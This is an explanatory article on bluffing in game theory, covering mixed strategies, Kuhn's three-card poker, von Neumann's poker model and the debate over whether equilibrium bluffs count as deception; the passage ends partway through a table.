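# Bluffing in Game Theory: Mixed Strategies, Hidden Information and the Limits of Standard Models

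## What a bluff is and the game theory needed to analyse one

A bluff is a bet or other move that represents a stronger position than the player holds, made to change the opponent's response. The standard examples come from poker, though generals and negotiators bluff too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has covered bluffing since the 1920s. One hand of a very small poker game can introduce most of the ideas needed to analyse a bluff.

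### One hand of poker

Ann and Ben play for chips. Before the deal, each must put one chip, called the *ante*, in the middle of the table. The chips in the middle, now two, are called the *pot*. Ben has a nine, face up. Ann draws a card that only she sees. Both players know that it is equally likely to be an ace, which beats a nine, or a two, which loses to it.

Ann may now *bet*, which here means adding two chips to the pot, or *check*, which means adding nothing. If she checks, she turns up her card at once and the higher card takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can *call* or *fold*. If he calls, he matches Ann's two chips and they go to the *showdown*, where Ann turns up her card and the higher card takes all six chips. If he folds, he gives up his claim to the pot and Ann takes it without showing her card.

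If Ann's card is a two and she checks, she loses her ante. If she bets, she wins Ben's ante with the worse card if he folds, but loses three chips instead of one if he calls. Her bet is a bluff, a word that Ferguson and Ferguson use in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* for a bet that the player expects to lose if the opponent calls. With an ace, the same two chips would be a *value bet*, made with a strong hand in the hope that a weaker hand will call, and Ben cannot tell from the bet which kind it is.

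Bluffing depends on *hidden information*, which is something relevant, such as a card, that one player knows and another does not. In chess, nobody can pretend to have an extra rook because both players can see the board. In poker models of this kind, as Ferguson and Ferguson point out, only the deal is hidden, and the players see every action that follows.

Ann has to bluff some of the time, and unpredictably, to profit from seeing a card that Ben cannot see. If she never bluffs and bets only her aces, Ben folds whenever she bets once he has noticed. She then wins one chip with each ace and loses one with each two, so she breaks even in the long run. If she bets every card, Ben's best response is to call every time. She then wins three chips with each ace and loses three with each two, so she still breaks even.

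### Matching pennies

Poker once had a reputation for being impossible to analyse mathematically because players bluff. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn refers to the psychological aspects of the game that "supposedly render it inaccessible to mathematical treatment", then analyses a simple version of the game mathematically. The easiest example to start with is a game without cards.

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each place a coin under one hand, heads or tails up, and uncover the coins at the same time. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann one chip. If they differ, Ann pays Ben one chip. In the table, Ann's result comes first in each cell and Ben's second.

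| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, provided nobody charges the players a fee.

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation a player may face. In matching pennies, each player has two, heads and tails. In the card game, Ann has four because her plan must cover both cards, the ace and the two, while Ben has two because he acts only after a bet. In a *mixed strategy*, a player chooses among actions with set probabilities. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, compares this to drawing from an urn. The player sets a probability for each pure strategy,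 draws a number according to those probabilities, and plays the strategy with that number.

Players leave decisions to chance because opponents can exploit predictable choices. Suppose Ann shows heads every time. Ben notices, shows tails every time, and wins a chip from her each round because the coins differ. Now suppose Ann shows heads in 70 rounds out of 100, in random order. Ben's *best response*, the strategy that earns him the most against hers, is still tails every time. Ann then wins 30 rounds and loses 70, an average loss of 0.40 chips a round. If she strictly alternates heads and tails, she shows heads half the time but does even worse, because Ben always knows which is next.

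More generally, let Ann show heads with probability *p*, each round independently of the last. When Ben shows heads she averages

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

and when he shows tails she averages 1 − 2*p*. One of these figures is the negative of the other. Unless both are zero, then, one of them is a loss for Ann, and Ben can pick it. Both are zero only when *p* is one half. At 50–50 Ann averages nothing whatever Ben does. He may study her for years, or hear her announce her strategy before they sit down, and it will not help him, because he still does not know the next coin.

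The 50–50 mixture protects Ann but doesn't take advantage of Ben's mistakes. If Ben shows heads every time, Ann could win a chip a round by doing the same, but her mixture still earns zero on average. Kjeldsen reports the complaint that this approach is too defensive, since it gives a player the best available result in the worst possible case. A game against a weak opponent may be far from that worst case.

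Ben can also protect himself by mixing 50–50, which keeps Ann from averaging more than zero, just as her own mixing keeps her from averaging less. Zero is therefore the *value* of the game to Ann, the highest average payoff that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can guarantee whatever the opponent does. With pure strategies alone, Ann can guarantee herself only −1, and Ben can guarantee only that she gets no more than +1. Mixed strategies close this gap, and the minimax theorem states that they do so in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. The value need not be zero. In the little poker game, it is positive for Ann because she privately sees her card.

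A pair of 50–50 mixtures is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. No other pair in matching pennies has this property. If Ann leaned towards heads, Ben would answer with tails, and Ann would then want to switch to tails. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, even if the payoffs do not add up to zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are the ones that guarantee the value.

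While Ben mixes 50–50, Ann earns zero with any strategy, so her own payoff gives her no reason to choose 50–50 over simply playing heads. The reason to mix is that Ben could exploit her if she favoured one side. People at a table also don't usually use a random device to choose their moves. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, therefore interpret a mixed strategy as the other players' belief about what someone will do. Under this interpretation, Ann may have firmly decided on heads while Ben considers heads and tails equally likely.

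### Updating a belief after a bet

In matching pennies Ben learns nothing before he moves. In the card game he sees Ann bet, and her bet is evidence about her card. *Bayes' rule* gives the correct way to use it. The probability of a hypothesis, once the evidence is in, equals the probability that hypothesis and evidence occur together, divided by the total probability of the evidence. For Ann's card:

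P(two, given a bet) = P(two) × P(bet with a two) ÷ [P(two) × P(bet with a two) + P(ace) × P(bet with an ace)]

Suppose that Ann bets with every ace and with one two in four. Then the chance that a bet comes from a two is

(0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.125 ÷ 0.625 = 0.2.

Before the bet Ben gave the two a chance of one half. Now he gives it one fifth.

For convenience, we follow Ferguson and Ferguson and treat the chips already in the pot as belonging to nobody, so folding costs Ben nothing more. If he calls, he risks two chips to win four (the two antes and Ann's bet). He wins one time in five, so calling earns him an average of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 chips, and he folds.

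But if Ben folds to every bet, Ann should bet with all her twos. Her bet then carries no information, the chance of a two returns to one half, and a call earns Ben 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = +1 chip. So Ben should start calling, Ann should then stop bluffing, and Ben should go back to folding. This is the same cycle as in matching pennies, and the solution is again for both players to mix. The right proportions depend on the sizes of the bet and the pot, and Kuhn's three-card game shows how to find them.

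Ben's calculation required him to know that Ann bluffs with a quarter of her twos, which he could not learn from any card. Equilibrium reasoning assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, though not the other's card. Brandenburger and Aumann give sufficient conditions for equilibrium between two players. If each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects of them, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. These conditions are demanding for strangers at a card table. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, Ann can play a strategy that guarantees her the value of the game without knowing anything about Ben, and it is safe even if he discovers it. But if Ben knows her strategy, she cannot mislead him about how often she bluffs.

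### Borel and von Neumann

The French mathematician Émile Borel published his first note on games of this kind in 1921. By Kjeldsen's account, Borel described what are now called pure strategies as "methods of play", let a player choose among them by chance, and asked whether some mixture would protect that player whatever the opponent did. He found that one would in symmetric games with three pure strategies and, by 1923, in those with five, but he expected this to fail for larger numbers. John von Neumann presented his own theory at Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928, with a proof of the minimax theorem for any finite number of strategies. Leonard (2009) relates in *New Light on von Neumann* that Borel had dwelt on the advantage of being the better psychologist, whereas von Neumann concluded that this advantage disappears in a two-player zero-sum game. The 1928 paper also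 promised a worked example of simplified poker to show numerically that a player needs to "bluff", which von Neumann proposed to count as empirical support for the theory. Bluffing, previously seen as a matter of nerve and character, could now be justified by calculation, although von Neumann did not publish the full poker model until his 1944 book.

### Lies, deception and bluffs

Everyday language often doesn't distinguish between lies, deception and bluffs. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. *Deception* is anything a person does to give someone a false belief or keep them in one, which can include lying, saying something true or staying silent. A *bluff* represents a stronger position than the player holds, in order to change what the opponent does.

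Ann's bet with a two is a bluff, but it is hardly a lie, because betting two chips asserts nothing and the rules allow it with any card. It is harder to say whether she deceives Ben. When he folds, he gives up the winning card, but he believed there was a one-in-five chance that she held a two, and given her strategy he was right. If he saw her card afterwards, he would have no reason to change his policy for the next hand.

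One can conclude from this that the theory leaves out deception. Ann keeps her card secret by being unpredictable, much as she would keep her choice secret in matching pennies, where there is no strong or weak position to misrepresent. But a defender of the theory can reply that her bet in this hand achieved enough to satisfy most bluffers. It moved Ben's belief from one half to one fifth, away from the truth, and won Ann a pot she would otherwise have lost.

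The disagreement matters most when the victim is wrong about the deceiver's strategy as well as the card. For example, the victim may misjudge where an army plans to land, or whether a partner who has been honest so far will stay honest. A theory in which all the players know one another's strategies has no obvious way to account for such mistakes, so it is unclear whether it explains deception or only unpredictability.

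## Kuhn's three-card poker: how often to bluff

The analysis with Ben's nine face up showed only that Ann should bluff with some of her twos and that Ben should call some of her bets. The bluffing and calling frequencies are easiest to find in a game that Kuhn published in 1950. He kept poker's ante, bet and showdown, cut the pack to three cards, and worked out every optimal strategy for both players. Each player holds a hidden card, so both can bluff.

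### The rules, and the moves to rule out

The cards are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the higher card wins. Ann and Ben each ante one chip and draw one card, and the third card stays face down. Ann acts first and can bet one chip or check. If she bets, Ben calls or folds. If she checks, Ben can check or bet one chip. If he checks, they show their cards and the winner takes the antes. If he bets, Ann calls or folds. Neither player can raise, so a hand can play out in five ways.

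| Ann | Ben | Ann again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | Ben wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | Ann wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

For each card she might draw, Ann can plan to bet, to check and then call, or to check and then fold. That gives her 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. Ben needs a response to a bet and a response to a check with each card, so he has four plans per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn shortened these lists by removing dominated moves. One move *dominates* another if it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do, and better against at least one of those things.

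A player should never call with a 1, which always loses a showdown, or fold a 3, which always wins one. Once both players know this, Ann has no reason to bet a 2, because Ben would fold a 1 and call with a 3. She does better to check and then call if Ben bets, since she loses the same two chips to a 3 and may catch Ben bluffing with a 1. Ben gains nothing by betting a 2 after a check either, because Ann would fold a 1 and call with a 3. If Ben has a 3, he should always bet after a check, because Ann may call with a 2, and he still wins the pot if she folds.

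Five choices remain:

- Ann bets a 1 with probability α. This is her bluff.
- Ann checks a 2, and if Ben then bets she calls with probability β.
- Ann bets a 3 with probability γ. This is her value bet.
- Ben bets a 1 after a check with probability *x*. This is his bluff.
- Ben calls a bet with a 2 with probability *y*.

### Solving the game by indifference

An *indifference condition* is an equation that sets one player's probabilities so that the opponent earns the same from two actions. Without it, Ann and Ben would keep changing their strategies in response to each other, as in matching pennies. As before, the chips already in the pot belong to neither player.

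Ben's calls have to leave Ann indifferent about bluffing with a 1. If she checks it, she wins nothing more, because a 2 beats her at the showdown and a 3 bets her out of the hand. If she bets, she risks one chip to win the two antes. Ben is equally likely to hold a 2 or a 3. He calls with every 3 and with a share *y* of his 2s, so he folds with probability (1 − *y*)/2 and calls with probability (1 + *y*)/2. Ann breaks even when

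2 × (1 − *y*)/2 = 1 × (1 + *y*)/2, which gives *y* = 1/3.

Ben's bluffs have to leave Ann indifferent about calling with a 2. A call costs her one chip and can win three, the two antes and Ben's bet, so she breaks even if she wins one time in four. Ben bets all his 3s and a share *x* of his 1s. The bluffs make up a quarter of his bets when

*x* ÷ (1 + *x*) = 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/3.

Turn the table round, and Ben holds a 2 while Ann bets. He too must pay one chip for a chance at three. Ann's bets come from a share α of her 1s and a share γ of her 3s, and Ben breaks even on a call when

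α ÷ (α + γ) = 1/4, which gives α = γ/3.

That leaves Ann's calls with a 2, which have to make Ben indifferent about bluffing with a 1 after she checks. She has checked all her 2s and a share 1 − γ of her 3s. His bluff wins two chips when she folds a 2, and loses one when she calls with a 2 or a 3. So

2 × (1 − β) = β + (1 − γ), which gives β = γ/3 + 1/3.

Ann can choose any γ from 0 to 1, because betting and checking with a 3 earn her the same on average. She wins an extra chip by betting if Ben calls with a 2, or by checking if he bluffs with a 1, and he does each a third of the time he holds that card. Kuhn therefore found one optimal strategy for Ben and a family of them for Ann.

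| | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bets a 3 | never | 1/2 | always |
| Ann bets a 1 | never | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ann calls with a 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ben bets a 1 after a check | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben calls with a 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Kuhn called checking a 3 "underbidding", and between the two ends of the family Ann both bluffs and underbids. At γ = 0 she never makes the first bet, but Ben must still plan to call a third of the time when he holds a 2. If he planned to call less often, Ann would have a reason to start bluffing, and if he planned to call more often, she would start betting her 3s. Researchers still use the family as a benchmark. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak play at poker, uses the strategy with γ = 1 as its reference equilibrium for this game.

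If Ann sometimes bluffs with a 1, she must also bet some of her 3s. Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, consider the case where she bets some of her 1s and none of her 3s. Ben then knows that every bet is a bluff and calls with every 2, so Ann does better to stop bluffing. They checked every combination in this way. A player can make each of the five choices always, never or sometimes, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cases. They rejected 240, and the three that remain are the two ends of Kuhn's family of strategies and everything between them. They criticize Kuhn for not stating what each player believes at each decision. They required every action to be best given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and found the same strategies he did.

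### What the game is worth

The average over the six possible deals gives Ann's expected winnings per hand:

(1/6) × [α(1 − 3*y*) + β(3*x* − 1) + γ(*y* − *x*) − *x*]

If Ben plays *x* = *y* = 1/3, the first three terms vanish whatever values Ann chooses for α, β and γ, leaving −1/18. This is the value of the game to Ann. On average, she loses one chip to Ben every eighteen hands.

The cards favour neither player, so Ann's loss must come from the betting. Kuhn attributed it to her having to take the initiative. Loriente and Diez attribute it to information, because Ben sees what Ann does before he acts. Their explanation fits the details better. When Ann checks, she reveals something about her card, unless she checks with every card. When she bets, Ben can choose whether to pay to see it. Ben makes his own bluffs and value bets only after seeing what she does.

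### One bluff in four

When γ = 1, Ann always bets with a 3 and bets a third of the time with a 1. Suppose Ben holds a 2 in six hands, and Ann has a 3 in three of them and a 1 in the other three. She bets all three 3s and one of the 1s, so one of the four bets Ben faces is a bluff. If he calls all four, he wins three chips once and loses one chip three times, so he ends with as many chips as if he had folded every time.

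In the table, one player departs from these frequencies and the opponent plays the best reply. Any strategy not named there stays at its γ = 1 value.

| Who errs | Best reply | Ann's average per hand |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | | −1/18 |
| Ann never bluffs | Ben folds every 2 to a bet | −2/18 |
| Ann bluffs with every 1 | Ben calls with every 2 | −5/18 |
| Ben never bluffs | Ann folds every 2 to a bet and bets every 3 | +1/18 |
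| Ben bluffs with every 1 | Ann calls with every 2 and checks every 3 | +3/18 |

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent's best response. For Ann it is 1/18 if she never bluffs and 4/18 if she always does. For Ben the figures are 2/18 and 4/18. Always bluffing is therefore worse than never bluffing for both players, but by never bluffing Ben can still lose more than his whole advantage.

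Ann's bluffs serve to get her value bets called, so refusing to bluff hurts her only because she still bets her 3s. If she also stopped betting her 3s, and called with her 2s one third of the time, she would be at the γ = 0 end of Kuhn's family of optimal strategies and her expected result would return to −1/18.

Even a small error changes the opponent's best reply from a mixed strategy to a pure one. Loriente and Diez let Ann bluff with a third of her 1s and call with two thirds of her 2s, plus a small amount σ in each case. Ben should then stop bluffing and call with every 2, which raises his average winnings from 1/18 to 1/18 + σ/2. If he doesn't notice and keeps to his equilibrium strategy, Ann's error costs her nothing. When Ben is the one who bluffs and calls too often by σ, Ann should never bluff and should call with every 2, which improves her average result by σ/3. The game becomes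 even at σ = 1/6, when Ben bluffs and calls half the time instead of a third.

Exploiting such errors is risky because the opponent can adapt. If Ben calls with every 2 and never bluffs, Ann can bet only her 3s and fold her 2s to every bet, winning an average of a sixth of a chip per hand from him. He should depart from equilibrium only while he believes that she will not adjust her play.

### Changing the size of the bet

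Kuhn then varied the ante, *a*, and the bet, *b*. This changes the odds the bluffer offers the caller, and the frequencies change with them.

| Size of the bet | Ann's opening bets | Ben's bluffs after a check | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* < *a* | every 3, and *b*/(2*a* + *b*) of her 1s | *b*/(2*a* + *b*) of his 1s | −*b*²/[6(2*a* + *b*)] |
| *b* = *a* | the family above | 1/3 of his 1s | −*a*/18 |
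| *a* < *b* < 2*a* | none | *b*/(2*a* + *b*) of his 1s | −*b*(2*a* − *b*)/[6(2*a* + *b*)] |
| *b* ≥ 2*a* | none | none | 0 |

With an ante of two chips and a bet of one, Ben bluffs with one 1 in five. The caller pays one chip for a chance to win five, so calling breaks even when a sixth of the bets are bluffs, or one bluff for every five value bets. A larger bet makes calling cost more relative to the pot, so Ben can bluff more often before the caller profits. With an ante of two and a bet of three, Ben bluffs with three 1s in seven.

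Ann can choose γ freely only because the bet equals the ante. When she holds a 3, she compares how often Ben will call with a 2 and how often he will bluff with a 1. If the bet is smaller than the ante, he calls more often than he bluffs, so she bets every 3. If it is larger, he bluffs more often than he calls, so she does better to check every 3 and wait for him to bet. But if she never bets a 3, she cannot bet a 1 either, because Ben would know she was bluffing. So when the bet is between one and two antes, only Ben bluffs, though Ann still sets traps by checking her 3s.

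Ben stops bluffing too once the bet reaches twice the ante. Ann checks every card, so when he holds a 1 she is as likely to have a 3 as a 2. Even if she folded every 2, his bluff would win 2*a* half the time and lose *b* half the time, so it would make no profit when *b* is at least 2*a*. Ben then bets only his 3s, Ann folds her 2s, and the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies with a value of zero. Whether bluffing is worthwhile therefore depends on the stakes as well as on hidden information. Ann's handicap, measured in antes, is greatest when the bet is one ante.

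### Why keep to the right frequency?

In the original game, Ann at γ = 1 is supposed to bluff with a third of her 1s. But if Ben calls with a third of his 2s, she loses one chip on average with a 1, whether she bets or checks. She could always bluff or never bluff and do no worse, so, as in matching pennies, her own payoff gives her no reason to keep to the right frequency.

Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls situations like this neutral equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, but not the only one. If it is rational to follow the mixture, it is just as rational to make any of the moves in it or to mix them in another proportion. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, traces the problem to ordinary decision theory, using the example of a traveller choosing between two flights. If one flight is better, a coin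 toss only risks picking the worse one, and if they are equally good, the toss is no better than choosing either. Someone who tosses a coin gains nothing and chooses to know less about their own next move than they could.

The oldest reply is that Ann's equilibrium strategy is safe, because it guarantees her −1/18 whatever Ben does, and the alternatives don't. Zollman accepts the guarantee but denies that it settles which strategy she should play. A player who maximises expected winnings acts on her best estimate of what her opponent will do and gives no special weight to the worst case. If Ann thinks Ben calls with fewer than a third of his 2s, she should bluff with every 1. Recommending the safe strategy therefore requires a principle that ordinary decision theory lacks. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, remark that a foundation for optimal play in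 two-player zero-sum games has been surprisingly hard to find, and they try to supply one from axioms about how a player should behave across different games. One axiom makes it irrelevant how a player divides probability among indistinguishable actions. Another requires that a strategy optimal in two games remain optimal when the player is unsure which of them she is playing.

Zollman takes seriously the replies that poker players themselves give. Many have felt that a stronger opponent knew what they were about to do. Against such an opponent, Ann should want to toss a coin to decide whether to bluff, because Ben can't predict the toss even if he can work out her reasoning. Randomising won't help her, though, if some mannerism shows Ben when she is bluffing.

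A less mysterious version of the same reply is based on learning. People usually play many hands, and over hundreds of them Ben can estimate how often Ann bluffs and notice any lasting error. Zollman reports that the professional player Annie Duke faced Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she could. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy that minimised her greatest possible loss, and beat him. A player who could recall every past hand might plan a long sequence of bluffs without randomising and still reveal no pattern. Ordinary players don't have that kind of memory, and Zollman draws on Icard's *Why Be Random?* for the general point that randomising can compensate for such limits.

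Other theorists answer that nobody needs to toss a coin. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that when the cards come from a continuous range, the deal itself can supply the randomness, because the player can bluff with some worthless cards and not with others. Kuhn's pack is too small for this, since Ann has just one worthless card, but she could let her decision depend on the time, the size of Ben's stack, or anything else whose influence he will not discover. John Harsanyi generalised the idea. Suppose each player has slight private reasons, changing from hand to hand, for preferring one move to another. Ann might bluff whenever she feels bold. She then has a definite preference every time and never mixes, but Ben cannot see her mood, so to him she seems to bluff with a fixed probability. Harsanyi proved that in most games, as these private reasons weaken, the behaviour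 that the opponent sees approaches the mixed equilibrium.

This is close to Brandenburger and Aumann's reading of a mixed strategy as the opponent's uncertainty. Zollman describes their reading as a near-consensus among theorists who study players' beliefs, and he concludes that randomising is valuable only as a means to being unpredictable. That seems right for a long match between two players, and it is enough to justify Kuhn's one in three, because Ben will eventually notice if Ann departs from it. The case for keeping to that frequency is weak in a single hand between strangers, where Ann can expect no punishment for bluffing too much. If she has any opinion about Ben's habits, her best reply is almost always a pure strategy. How closely real players keep to such frequencies is a question for experiments.

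### Does the bluff deceive?

Kuhn's game has exact probabilities for everything Ben believes, so it can serve as a test for the question left open by the distinction between lies, deception and bluffs. The economist Joel Sobel formally defines these terms for games in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) and holds that lying and deception are both compatible with equilibrium.

In his basic model a sender knows the true state of the world, and a receiver sees the sender's message and then acts. Here Ann is the sender, her card is the state, and her bet or check is the message. A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. Whether anyone believes it makes no difference. *Deception*, by contrast, depends only on the receiver's beliefs. A message deceives if the sender could have sent a different one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally,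 a message *m* is deceptive, given the true state, if there is another message *n*, one that leaves the truth some probability, such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (some belief that rules out the truth), with *p* less than 1.

When only two states are possible, this just means that the receiver gives the truth a lower probability after *m* than after *n*.

Sobel defines the consequences of a message separately. A message does *damage* if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for them in the true state. A message is a *charade* if the sender would have done better with a different message had the receiver known everything. He defines a *bluff* as a charade that also deceives.

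Take γ = 1 again, and let Ann hold a 1 and Ben a 2. Before she acts, Ben thinks a 1 and a 3 equally likely. If she checks, he knows that she has a 1, because she would have bet a 3. If she bets, he gives the 1 a probability of 1/4. In Sobel's equation,

(1/4 on the 1, 3/4 on the 3) = 1/4 × (certainty of the 1) + 3/4 × (certainty of the 3),

so the bet is deceptive with *p* = 1/4. It would be so even on a stricter standard that Sobel considers and rejects, which compares the receiver's belief with the one he started from, since 1/4 is also less than 1/2. The bet is a charade too. If Ben could see the card he would call, and Ann would lose two chips where a check would have lost her one. By Sobel's definitions she is bluffing. She is not lying, because a bet has no accepted meaning.

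Damage is harder to judge, because Sobel's definition does not strictly apply. In Sobel's model a message cannot itself change what the receiver stands to win or lose, but a bet raises the stakes. When Ann holds the 1 and Ben holds the 2, he wins one chip if she checks. If she bets, he folds two times in three and loses a chip, and calls one time in three and wins two. His average is then zero, so the bluff leaves him one chip worse off. The definition of deception still applies because it concerns only beliefs.

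The effect of Ann's bluff also depends on Ben's card. If he holds the 3, he knows from her bet that she has the 1, because she never bets a 2. Had she checked, he would have given the 1 a probability of only 2/5. Betting a 1 therefore deceives Ben if he has the 2 but informs him if he has the 3, and Ann doesn't know which he has. She can also deceive him with a strong card. At γ = 1/2, when Ben holds the 2, he gives her 3 a probability of 3/4 after a bet and 3/8 after a check, so checking a 3 is deceptive. It isn't a bluff in Sobel's sense, because she would lose nothing by checking if Ben could see her card.

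Sobel argues that in two-player zero-sum games with an informed sender, bluffs don't occur in pure-strategy equilibria, but a sender who mixes is bluffing except in unusual cases. Kuhn's results fit this claim. When the bet in his game is more than twice the ante, both players use pure strategies and neither bluffs.

The opposing view is that nobody has been deceived. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel discusses, take deception to mean planting false beliefs and exploiting them, and count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior facts and the players' actual strategies. Such beliefs, they write, are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". Ben's belief is not false by this definition, because when he puts the chance of a bluff at a quarter, a quarter of the bets he faces are bluffs. One can even say that Ann's strategy informs him. When she has a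 1 and he has a 2, she checks two thirds of the time, after which he is certain she has the 1, and bets one third of the time, after which he gives it a probability of a quarter. His average belief in the truth in these hands is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, up from the half he started with.

Sobel answers this argument in his discussion of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. He observes that a rational receiver is not deceived on average, but that the sender still leads the receiver to a worse decision in particular cases. The receiver knows this will happen and can prevent it only by ignoring the messages altogether. Ben is in much the same position. He could ignore her bets and call with every 2, but then he would pay off all her 3s.

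Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build on Sobel's distinction and note that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver. If every seller exaggerates by ten per cent, buyers subtract ten per cent. Ben cannot make a similar correction in a single hand, because he knows that one in four of Ann's bets is a bluff but not which one. Unlike Sobel, Bertomeu and Cheynel measure deception by the gap between what the receiver comes to believe and what the sender believes. On that measure Ann's honest bet with a 3 would be slightly deceptive too, because it leaves Ben only three-quarters convinced. Sobel avoids this result by comparing the bet with her other options, and he thinks that counting every inaccurate belief as deception is too broad a standard for games of this sort.

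Common usage supports Sobel's view. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophical paper on the ethics of bluffing, treats bluffing as a type of deception and says poker differs from everyday life because the players know bluffing is part of the game. That knowledge may excuse Ann, but Ben still folds the better card because of her bluff. Defenders of the narrower definition can reply that Ben has nothing to correct and still wins, on average, one chip every eighteen hands.

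The two sides agree on every number but disagree about which of Ben's beliefs the word "deception" should refer to. Sobel looks at Ben's belief about Ann's card in this hand, which her bet moves away from the truth. His opponents look at Ben's belief about how Ann plays, which is correct throughout. The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel base their own theory of deception on mistakes about how people play.

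## Von Neumann's poker: which hands should bluff

Kuhn's pack gives Ann only one worthless card, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with it. With more cards, she has many weak hands, and it matters which of them she bets. Von Neumann's poker model shows which ones to bet. It also shows how a player can bluff unpredictably when the deal is the only source of chance.

In the model, Ann and Ben each independently draw a number between 0 and 1 as their hand and see only their own. The higher number wins. Real poker hands are harder to analyse because some types, such as a pair, are far more common than others. According to *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018), von Neumann avoided this problem by giving each player one of *S* equally likely numbers, then taking the limit in which the numbers fill the whole range from 0 to 1. A hand of 0.8 therefore beats 80 per cent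 of the hands an opponent might hold.

### Borel's game and von Neumann's

Borel had already studied a game with hands of this kind, which he called *la relance* ("the raise") in a 1938 book. In it, Ann and Ben each ante one chip. Ann then either bets *B* chips or folds and loses her ante. If she bets, Ben calls or folds. Von Neumann changed only one rule in the version he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). If Ann doesn't bet, she checks instead of folding, and the higher hand immediately takes both antes.

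In Borel's game, Ben folds every hand below some cut-off *c*. As in the earlier games, the chips in the pot belong to nobody, so Ann gains nothing by folding. Ben chooses *c* so that she gains nothing on average by bluffing either. A bluff wins two chips when Ben folds and loses her bet, *B*, when he calls, so 2*c* = *B*(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = *B*/(*B* + 2). If the bet is two chips, the size of the pot, Ben calls with the better half of his hands. Ann bets the better half of hers for value and bluffs with half of the rest, and she loses a quarter of a chip per hand on average.

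Against good play, it makes no difference which hands below 1/2 Ann bluffs with, since they all lose when Ben calls. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the best of them, those between 1/4 and 1/2. A bluff with 0.4, for example, still wins if Ben mistakenly calls with 0.3. In von Neumann's game, Ann should instead bluff with her worst hands.

### The three cut-offs

Ann's optimal strategy in von Neumann's game has two cut-offs, *a* and *b*. She bluffs with hands below *a*, checks with hands between *a* and *b*, and bets for value with hands above *b*. Ben calls with hands above *c*, which lies between *a* and *b*. Ferguson and Ferguson find all three cut-offs using indifference conditions like those in Kuhn's game, one for each borderline hand.

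Suppose Ben holds exactly *c* and Ann bets. He beats all her bluffs and loses to all her value bets. A call wins *B* + 2 chips against a bluff and loses *B* against a value bet, so he breaks even when

(*B* + 2)*a* = *B*(1 − *b*).

Now suppose Ann holds exactly *a*. If she checks, she wins the two chips in the pot whenever Ben's hand is lower, for an average of 2*a*. If she bluffs, she wins two when he folds and loses *B* when he calls. The two moves earn the same when

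2*c* − *B*(1 − *c*) = 2*a*.

Finally, let Ann hold exactly *b*. Her hand beats everything Ben would fold, so against those hands she wins the pot whether she bets or checks. The bet makes a difference only when he calls. It then wins *B* more from hands between *c* and *b*, and loses *B* more to hands above *b*. These balance when

*b* − *c* = 1 − *b*,

which puts *b* halfway between *c* and 1. Solving the three equations together gives

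*a* = *B* / [(*B* + 1)(*B* + 4)]

*b* = (*B*² + 4*B* + 2) / [(*B* + 1)(*B* + 4)]

*c* = *B*(*B* + 3) / [(*B* + 1)(*B* + 4)].

The value of the game to Ann is *B*/[(*B* + 1)(*B* + 4)], the same expression as for *a*.

With a bet of two chips, *a* is 1/9, *c* is 5/9 and *b* is 7/9. Ann bluffs with the lowest ninth of her hands, bets the top two ninths for value and checks the rest. A third of her bets are therefore bluffs. Ben calls with the top four ninths of his hands, and Ann wins a ninth of a chip per hand on average. She now wins rather than loses because she is allowed to check. She could break even by checking every hand, so she bets only when betting does better.

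Her ratio of bluffs to value bets is *B* to *B* + 2, as in Kuhn's game, because Ben gets the same odds when he calls. When the bet equals the ante, one in four of her bets is again a bluff.

### Why the worst hands bluff

The table gives Ann's average winnings with four hands when the bet is two chips and Ben calls above 5/9.

| Ann's hand | If she checks | If she bets | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
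| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | bluff |
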